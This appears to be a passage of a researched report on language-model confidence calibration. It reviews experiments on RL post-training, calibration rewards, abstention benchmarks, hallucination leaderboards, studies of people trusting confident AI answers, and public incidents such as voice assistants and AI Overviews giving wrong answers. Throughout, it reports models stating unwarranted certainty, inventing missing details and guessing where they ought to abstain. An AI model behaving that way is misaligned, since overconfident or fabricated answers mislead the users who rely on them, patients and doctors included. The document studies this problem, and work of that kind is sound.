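One likely mechanism is that reinforcement learning concentrates probability on the replies it rewards. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) measured this on a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The entropy of the model's output fell steadily during reinforcement learning, leaving fewer replies it was at all likely to give.

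If concentration kept the order of the answers, the model would resemble the earlier System A and rescaling could repair it, but if the order was lost, the model would resemble System B. Expected calibration error (ECE) could rise in either case, so the experiments that also report AUROC, which measures ranking, are more informative.

### What ordinary reinforcement learning did to stated confidence

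In the most useful of these experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. To vary how answerable the questions were, they kept both necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest. They trained one version of the model with ordinary reinforcement learning, giving it 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then measured its confidence in several ways, on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

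| Source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | AUROC elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| After ordinary training, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same model, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Same model, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
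| Same model, second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| After training that rewards calibration, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Ordinary training lowered the ECE of the model's stated confidence on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model made fewer mistakes. Its stated confidence had been a weak guide to which answers were wrong, and after training it was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. The ECE of 0.37 equals the share of answers the model got wrong, which is the ECE a model would have if it stated 100% confidence every time. The same holds on the other datasets, where the model got 46% of answers wrong and had an ECE of 0.46. *Know When You're Wrong* describes the same effect in another small model, Qwen3-4B, where reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy.

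Damani and colleagues consider the same trained model's token probabilities a poor measure of confidence because they were nearly as overconfident as the stated figures. On HotpotQA, however, token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any other method in the table. They were a fairly good signal of when the model was wrong, even though it stated near-total confidence in everything. In a second experiment, on mathematics, their AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance. A long derivation probably leads the model to give its answer a higher probability than a short lookup does, whether or not the derivation contains a mistake.

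### Paying for honest confidence

The last row of the table comes from Damani and colleagues' alternative, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model has to give a confidence *q* with each answer, and its reward is

reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are:

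| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

Stating the true probability earns the most. Under CLEF's K1 measure, the same system did best by reporting complete certainty.

The rule also has to discourage bad answers. If the reward consisted of the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect 0 by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence, and Damani and colleagues warn that larger models trained only for calibration may learn to do this. With the point for correctness added, a model that reports confidence *p* in an answer with probability *p* of being right receives *p*² on average, so answers more likely to be right always have a higher average reward. This would not hold with a logarithmic penalty. An answer with an even chance of being right, given with 50% confidence,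 would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for an absurd answer given with 0% confidence.

RLCR cut the ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The training reward mattered much more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. When the researchers prompted the ordinary model to analyse its own doubts, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip that analysis, its ECE was still only 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long.

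The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. An ECE of 0.21 is much better than 0.46, but it still means the confidence figures were off by 21 percentage points on average. The figures for the model's different answers to the same question added up to about 100% on HotpotQA and to more than that on other datasets. Watson's percentages on *Jeopardy!* sometimes totaled more than 100% for a similar reason. The test covered only a 7-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't show how well the method works on systems with far more knowledge.

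Later work found that models trained with calibration rewards tend to keep giving the same few confidence figures. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that after such training a model's average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, although its success rate was 39.1% lower. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand taught the model to use a wider range of figures, and this helped with all five training methods tested. Damani and colleagues also tried a supervised warm-up before their mathematics training. It gave them their best calibration, but accuracy on unrelated datasets was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the warm-up.

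*CALIBER* trains a model to give one confidence figure before it starts reasoning and another afterwards. The first should match the share of several attempts at the question that succeed, and the second should reflect the attempt the model has just made. The early figure could save effort on questions the model is unlikely to get right, a goal Microsoft's researchers also had for AskMSR. When the developers trained both figures together from the start, the early one collapsed to a few values and never recovered, so they now train in two stages.

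### Questions that have no answer

Confidence in an answer is of little use if the question can't be answered. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on such questions with AbstentionBench, which combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others depend on personal opinion or on events after the model's training. Many leave out a necessary detail. In one example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight.

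For mathematics and science, the researchers made unanswerable versions of existing problems by deleting everything before the final question. A language model then judged whether each reply abstained by saying "I don't know", asking for the missing detail or pointing out a false premise. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample, which is accurate enough to detect large differences between models but not differences of a few points.

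Models abstained on nearly all the questions in one dataset of known unknowns but on almost none in MediQ, a medical dataset. Model size made almost no difference. In the Llama family, models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average.

The more surprising result came from comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models from which their developers had made them. Extra training in reasoning raised accuracy, but it reduced the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. Letting one model reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, improved its accuracy but did not change how well it abstained. The models often made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

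To find out which stage of post-training harmed abstention, Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had released a copy after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences improved abstention in most categories but sharply reduced it for questions that lacked context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, made abstention worse. The harm came mainly from this stage, which rewards only right answers, and from a supervised stage that probably contained few incomplete questions, which is evidence against blaming post-training as a whole. Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing would predict the harm from rewarding only right answers.

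The figures all describe models from 2024 and early 2025, which developers have since replaced. A system prompt that listed the situations in which to abstain also raised abstention without causing many more needless refusals. At least some of the failures therefore came from default behavior that an instruction could change.

### Lost or left unsaid

The general finding that post-training makes models overconfident has two possible interpretations. Training may remove information that the pretrained model had about its likely errors, or the trained model may retain that information but not express it in its replies.

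The falling entropy during reinforcement learning supports the first reading, as does the AUROC of only 0.55 that Damani and colleagues' probe achieved on HotpotQA. But that probe was linear and used only one layer of the network. The same model's token probabilities did much better, so the model contained some information that the probe did not detect.

Reasoning models offer more direct evidence for the second interpretation. When Kirichenko and colleagues let their judge read the model's written reasoning as well as its final answer, the judge found more expressions of doubt, even where the answer was definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. Still, doubt in the reasoning is a poor signal if it appears everywhere. One of the models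 in AbstentionBench had learned to routinely write "Wait" and criticise its own work. When its reasoning was included, the judge counted it as abstaining on questions that it should have answered.

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that how informative a model's confidence is depends on where in the written reasoning it is measured. After reinforcement learning, confidence was informative only once the model had committed to one approach. In models trained by on-policy distillation, which corrects a model's own attempts with the help of another model, confidence was informative early on but could later be higher for worse answers. Using confidence from only the informative stretches to choose among several answers made the reinforcement-learning models 6.1 points more accurate than a simple majority vote did, which shows that training had not erased the information in their confidence.

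*Know When You're Wrong* reports that a further round of supervised fine-tuning restored well-calibrated confidence in Qwen3-4B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. The paper presents this as confirmation of its theory that reinforcement learning degrades calibration and supervised training repairs it. The result is weaker evidence that the information behind that confidence had survived reinforcement learning, because the extra training used examples selected or labelled for correctness, and the model could have relearned from them what it had lost.

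The second reading is better supported, at least for short factual questions. A model whose token probabilities rank its answers with an AUROC of 0.72 still has information about which answers are likely to be correct, even if it states total confidence in all of them. The question remains open for long mathematical reasoning. A cleaner test would measure the AUROC of every signal in one model before and after each stage of training. Damani and colleagues report token probabilities only for the trained model, so the pretrained model may have had an even better signal, and both readings could be partly true.

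If the information is still present, a company could rescale a number the model already computes and show it to users. Otherwise, only further training will help, and that training has so far had mixed results on unfamiliar subjects.

### How the newest models score

Current models make far fewer factual errors than those of a year ago. The most useful public comparison is AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis with questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so, as in *Jeopardy!*, a wrong answer lowers the score and abstaining does not. When the test appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54.

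The published figures are enough to estimate how often some models were right, wrong or neither (abstentions and partial answers). For instance, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20, so 37% of its answers must have been wrong. The other rows come from a later state of the same test and from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that drops questions that had become too easy.

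| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Neither | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly. It measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it should have abstained.

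On the first version of the test, the share of questions answered wrongly was 13 percentage points lower for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 than for GPT-5.5. If Fable 5.1 had guessed as often as GPT-5.5 on the questions it couldn't answer, that share would have been about 28%. Greater knowledge therefore accounts for about 9 points of the difference, and guessing less often accounts for the other 4.

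Gemini 4 Carbon gives fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 but less than a quarter as many wrong ones, because it declines to answer more than a third of the questions. About 93% of the answers it did give were right. It must be skipping mainly the questions it would get wrong, because if it skipped at random, it would have to be able to answer about 93% of all the questions correctly, and no model on the test gets more than 68% right. With a penalty of nine points for each mistake, Carbon would score about 17 per 100 questions and Fable 5.1 about −130.

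A low hallucination rate alone is much weaker evidence. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate on the current list, 4%, but it isn't among the top three by net score, so it answers at most about 48% of the questions correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the earlier version, 1%. A model that knows very little can reach such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

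Models may also have memorised the public questions. Artificial Analysis keeps part of the test private, and across 86 models the net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. The test records only whether a model answered and whether it was right, so it doesn't measure calibration.

Companies' own figures are harder to compare. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By that afternoon, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had changed the figures to 2% and 9.4%, which raised the claimed improvement from about threefold to nearly fivefold. OpenAI said the corrections reflected its best estimate of the models' performance. The definition of a hallucination rate can change the figure even more than such corrections do. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Fable 5.1's wrong answers are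 22% of all questions, about 24% of those it attempted and 69% of those it did not answer correctly, and any of these could count as its hallucination rate.

New models don't always abstain more than their predecessors. In a system card from September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered without documents. It gave more right answers, which raised its plain accuracy, but it also gave more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. For GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November, the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (2026), in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋*, reported strong benchmark results alongside complaints from developers that it hallucinated more. Complaints in the first hours after a launch are weak evidence of a trend, but higher scores on general benchmarks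 don't contradict them, since most of those benchmarks still don't penalize wrong answers.

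## Experiments on people who read confident answers

A language model's token probabilities can help identify its likely mistakes even when its replies all sound equally sure. Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that current models are still overconfident on average. Correcting this would help users only if accurate expressions of confidence led them to make better decisions. To test whether they do, researchers have given people AI answers, varied how sure those answers sounded, and recorded what the people believed and did.

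### What readers can tell from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how closely readers' confidence in a model's answers matches the model's internal confidence. They showed 122 people 40 questions each, with a model's answer and its usual explanation, and asked for the probability that the answer was right. The readers did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers took from its token probabilities. They picked questions from the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them.

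| Model | Type of question | AUROC of model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the readers did so only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, the readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

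Another 179 people saw answers that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Both the opening words and the length strongly affected how much people believed the answer. They trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least. But longer explanations didn't make them better at spotting mistakes. Their AUROC, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

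Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the opening words happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This was a re-analysis, so nobody in the experiment had used an assistant whose wording reliably matched its confidence.

However, the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer, but most knew too little about the subjects to choose a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

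### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source, including a web search. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. For some participants, half of these answers opened with a phrase expressing doubt.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
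|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| "It's not clear, but…" on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

The first-person phrase raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. The impersonal one had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. People without the AI were the most accurate, and also faster, probably because 93% of them searched the web, compared with only 19% of those who saw answers that expressed no doubt.

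The researchers had placed the phrases at random on right and wrong answers, so the phrases gave no information about which answers were wrong. They made people warier, which helps when the AI is wrong half the time. On answers that included it, "It's not clear, but" lowered people's accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong. By a rough calculation, if those effects stayed the same, random doubt would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than 15.2 ÷ (15.2 + 11.7), or about 57%, of the time. For "I'm not sure, but" the limit is about 70%. For doubt to help with a more accurate assistant, the assistant would have to express it mainly on its wrong answers.

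Expressing doubt can also lose companies business. Participants who saw the first-person phrase were less willing to use the system again, rating their willingness at 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no expression of doubt.

Readers may not notice mildly tentative wording. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) had 115 people rate 15 chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Ratings of how confident the chatbot sounded followed the accuracy of the advice and hardly depended on its tone. On a seven-point scale, accurate replies averaged 5.4 when worded confidently and 5.3 when worded tentatively, while inaccurate ones averaged 4.0 and 4.1. A typical tentative reply was "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", which signals much less doubt than "I'm not sure". Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people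 said they would seek a second opinion. The evidence is only exploratory, because tone, accuracy and disclaimers did not vary independently and no clinician checked which replies were accurate.

People also tend to rely on replies that give no sign of confidence. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's reply. The participants chose to rely on the reply about 90% of the time when it began with an expression of certainty, and about as often when it began with a plain phrase such as "The answer is". When it began with an expression of doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

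Zhou and colleagues then turned the task into a 50-round game, scored like *Jeopardy!*, in which looking the answer up earned no points. After each round, players learned whether they had chosen well. Players whose assistant's wording was always a reliable guide chose correctly 97% of the time. For a second group, the assistant gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. These players chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, although the wording was reliable again by then. For a third group, the assistant instead gave five right answers in doubtful wording. These players chose correctly 66% of the time in the first 20 rounds but 98% in the remaining 30.

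Confident mistakes did more lasting damage than needless doubt. Each group had only 25 people. The researchers also dropped the worst-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones, so the percentages are probably too high for people in general.

### Why displayed confidence sometimes makes no difference

Much of the conflict between experiments may arise because Zhou's players always had a safe alternative, while many of Steyvers's readers could only guess. Suppose an assistant is right on 90% of one half of its questions and 50% of the other half, and shows users which half is which. A user who accepts every answer is right 70% of the time. A user who instead checks the doubtful half against a source that is right 80% of the time reaches 85%. But a user who replaces the doubtful answers with guesses that are right 40% of the time reaches only 65%, which is worse than accepting everything.

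*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence scores made people more willing to accept high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones. But their decisions were no better, because they also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI. In another experiment it reviews, the accuracy people had observed influenced them more than the system's stated confidence. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), however, cites studies in which stating confidence as a percentage improved both performance and how closely people's trust matched the system's reliability. It also warns that people differ widely over what "very confident" means.

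Access to better sources doesn't explain everything. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) used difficult medical questions from the same collection as Kim and colleagues, and let their 192 participants search the web. One group saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer, a second saw a diagram with an uncertainty score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw a heat map that coloured uncertain words red. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information.

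None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The coloured words made people agree with the AI more often, whereas a warning should make them agree less. The bar and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers, but those who saw the diagram checked outside sources less, perhaps because they treated the detailed figures as a substitute for checking. The figures came from a different method in each group, and current methods often give high confidence to wrong answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of poor figures.

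People notice how certain an AI appears, even when that information doesn't help them. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high. The type of explanation didn't affect their confidence.

### How raters can train a model to sound sure

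If readers take plain statements as certain, it matters why models write so many of them. Zhou and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-3. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the version trained on human feedback used more expressions of certainty.

Raters give the feedback by comparing two replies to the same request and picking the better one. Developers train a reward model to score replies as the raters would, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely.

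Suppose a language model is right about obscure capitals 40% of the time. Asked for the capital of Vanuatu, it sometimes writes "It's Port Vila" and sometimes "I'm not sure, but maybe it's Port Vila". The two answers are equally correct, but if the reward model scores the first higher, training makes it more common and the second rarer. Over thousands of questions, the model largely stops expressing doubt, even though its knowledge of capitals need not change. Nobody compares the expressed doubt with the model's 40% accuracy during this process, so training removes a justified warning.

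Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on opening phrases alone. Plain openings averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. Reward models usually convert a difference in scores into a predicted preference with the same formula as Watson's logistic regression. By that formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain openings and expressions of doubt means the plain opening would be preferred in more than 99% of comparisons. Complete replies would give other figures, but these phrases contained no answers, so the penalty must have come from the wording.

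The raters' own preference was much weaker. In the datasets behind this reward model, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the replies that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected replies, so the raters didn't favor them. The essay *The Polite Liar* (2025) makes the stronger claim that raters often prefer a confident reply that is slightly wrong to a hedged one that is accurate. Zhou's counts can't confirm this because they don't distinguish correct replies from incorrect ones.

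The raters may have had a good reason for their choices. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine models on exam questions, 53% of the answers worded with certainty were right, compared with 32% of those worded with doubt. If the rated replies followed the same pattern, people who simply preferred correct answers would also have rejected more of the doubtful ones. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to penalise doubtful wording itself, even where the doubt was justified.

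### Doctors given wrong advice

Doctors know much more than the volunteers in these experiments, so they should be better at rejecting a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

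Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether either group would have done better alone.

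The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists were more easily misled. The 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

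Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* had the opposite problem. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own diagnosis in 487 of 569 cases (86%). The advice led to 139 corrections and 82 new mistakes, a very small gain. The doctors had committed to a diagnosis before they saw the advice, which may have made them harder to sway.

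People who ignore a system's good advice can lose most of its benefit. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 US physicians, half of whom could use a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

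A reliable confidence figure ought to help with both problems, because doctors could use it to decide when to follow the system and when to overrule it. IBM was already planning to show cancer doctors a confidence figure in 2013, but then replaced it with three colours. Few researchers have tested whether showing confidence helps. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only two studies that showed clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, the display improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI appeared highly certain. In the other, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts.

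Clinicians cannot rely on their own confidence to tell whether an AI is right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, they diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not depend on whether the AI was right.

### Members of the public with a medical problem

The largest of these experiments tested people with no medical training. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations. Participants had to name conditions that were possible causes and decide what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use.

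The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full descriptions directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than the control group, most of whom searched the web or went to health sites they trusted. The groups did about equally well at deciding what to do, but most people in every group chose wrongly.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary details. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, about 26 points fewer than when they had the full description. Participants then named a relevant condition in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the models had mentioned one.

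Better confidence estimates could do little about the missing details, but they might help participants choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so they did hardly better than by picking suggestions at random. They needed the suggestions ranked by how likely each was to be right, as in Watson's 2011 list of diagnoses. One participant instead explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

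Bean and colleagues didn't test such a ranking, and developers have since replaced all three models. A newer model might ask better questions and lose less information, but a high exam score would not prove that it does. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, it found a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Its results also did not predict which situations people would find hardest.

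### Short tasks and daily work

Most of these participants were paid a few dollars or pounds to spend less than an hour on invented problems. Kim and colleagues caution that people may act differently when the symptoms are their own, or after using a system many times. Someone who is afraid might check more carefully, or might find a reassuring answer harder to doubt.

The experiments' error rates were also artificial. Kim's participants saw four wrong answers in about 20 minutes. Someone who asks an assistant five questions a day, with 5% of the answers wrong, would see one about every four days and often never learn it was wrong. Zhou's players could learn how far to trust the wording because they got feedback after every round. At work, feedback may come months later or not at all, and long runs of good answers may make people stop checking.

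Experiments with doctors leave out much of what might help them catch an AI's mistakes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which tested whether physicians learn from evidence against an AI's suggestions, acknowledges that physicians normally have a patient's history and more than two possible actions to consider. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies used fixed written cases, whereas a doctor in a consultation can ask another question or order a test. These differences could make relying on AI safer in practice than the trials suggest, but time pressure could make it riskier.

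Records of real conversations avoid the artificial setting of an experiment but lack its measurements. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that these records contain what users write next, but mostly not what they believe or later decide. A user who stops replying after a confident answer may have accepted it, checked it elsewhere or given up.

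## Records of assistants in public and medical use

Everyday use of assistants produces records that no laboratory can, such as users' reports of mistakes and notes on patients treated with a program's help. The public records start before chatbots, with search engines that put one answer above all the others.

### Google's featured snippets

A featured snippet is a box at the top of Google's results that shows a passage from one web page. In 2017 the journalist Danny Sullivan wrote in Search Engine Land's *Google's "One True Answer" problem* that Google was presenting one page as the best answer even when that answer was terribly wrong. One snippet listed several US presidents as members of the Ku Klux Klan, without conclusive evidence.

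People who saw a Google snippet on a screen could compare it with the results below, but Google's smart speaker, Google Home, read it aloud on its own. Fortune (2017) reported that when a BBC journalist asked the speaker in March 2017 whether Barack Obama was planning a coup, it replied that he was and that he was "in bed with the Communist Chinese". Quartz reported that Amazon's Echo replied to the same question that it didn't understand. That was safer for the listener, but it doesn't show that Echo had detected a doubtful answer, since it may have had nothing to read out.

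Snippets, like other extractive systems, looked for a passage that fitted the question, which was not always a reliable one. Few reliable pages discuss whether a president is planning a coup, so a conspiracy site probably fitted that question best. The Outline's *Wrong Answer* reports that Google also named Obama as king of America, first because of a Breitbart article and later because of an article criticising that answer.

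In April 2017 Google strengthened its tool for users to report bad snippets, according to Poynter (2017). The tool can help correct an error once somebody notices it, but it doesn't stop the software from showing a doubtful passage in the first place. The examples also don't show how often snippets were wrong, because journalists looked for striking failures and nobody counted the correct ones.

### Voice assistants and medical questions

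*Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which 54 people used Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant to work through invented medical problems, such as choosing a headache remedy while taking a blood thinner. Participants questioned the assistants in their own words, then said what they would do. A doctor and a pharmacist rated the worst harm each action could cause.

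| Assistant | Tasks | Ended without a decision | Potentially harmful decisions | Harmful share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 136 | 92% | 2 | 18% |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 56% | 20 | 35% |
| Siri | 129 | 22% | 27 | 27% |

Of the 49 harmful decisions, 27 could have been fatal. Alexa led to the fewest, mainly because it rarely gave people anything to act on. People reached only 11 decisions with its help, 2 of them harmful, and 11 is too few to show that its answers were better than the other assistants'.

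Participants trusted Alexa least, giving it a median rating of 1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4 for Google Assistant and 6 for Siri, although Siri led to the most harmful decisions. Siri usually displayed web pages, and several participants said they trusted it because they could choose among the pages.

One participant told Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid, and asked how many drinks would be safe that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that drinking was fine until then. Such a reply shows no doubt because the software had not recognised the question as medical. In the most common pattern, seen in nine of the 44 cases analysed, the user left out important details and the assistant correctly answered the incomplete question. Bean and colleagues later saw people leave out details when using language models too.

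The percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use, because Bickmore and colleagues deliberately wrote problems that were too hard for these assistants. They recommended that medical assistants offer fixed choices or confirm what the user has said before giving advice. They don't report any changes by Apple, Amazon or Google.

### AI Overviews

In 2024 Google began placing AI Overviews, which are answers written by a language model, at the top of its search results. The startup Oumi tested them for the New York Times on SimpleQA, the benchmark OpenAI had used to compare GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports the results of two rounds of testing, from October 2025 and February 2026. The last row below is derived from the other two.

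| | With Gemini 2 | With Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Answers both correct and supported | 54% | 40% |

Changing the model behind AI Overviews cut the error rate from 15% to 9%, but it also made the answers harder to check. After the change, a reader who followed an Overview's links could confirm only two answers in five, whereas a snippet came from the page it linked to.

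Google told The Deep View that the study had "serious holes" (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026). It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that Oumi had used one AI model to grade another, and that the questions don't resemble real searches. These are good reasons to doubt the exact error rate, which may be lower for ordinary searches, but weaker reasons to doubt the improvement, because both rounds used the same questions.

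The estimate of total harm is much less reliable. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) says that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would make about 51 million of those answers wrong. But this assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and that people's searches are as difficult as SimpleQA's questions. If one search in five produced an overview and 3% of those were wrong, there would be about 3.4 million wrong answers an hour.

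The reported percentages also don't show how often Google withheld an answer because it had no good one. Google prints the same warning under every answer it gives, saying that AI responses may include mistakes. Like System B's confidence figures, the warning can't help anyone tell which answers are wrong.

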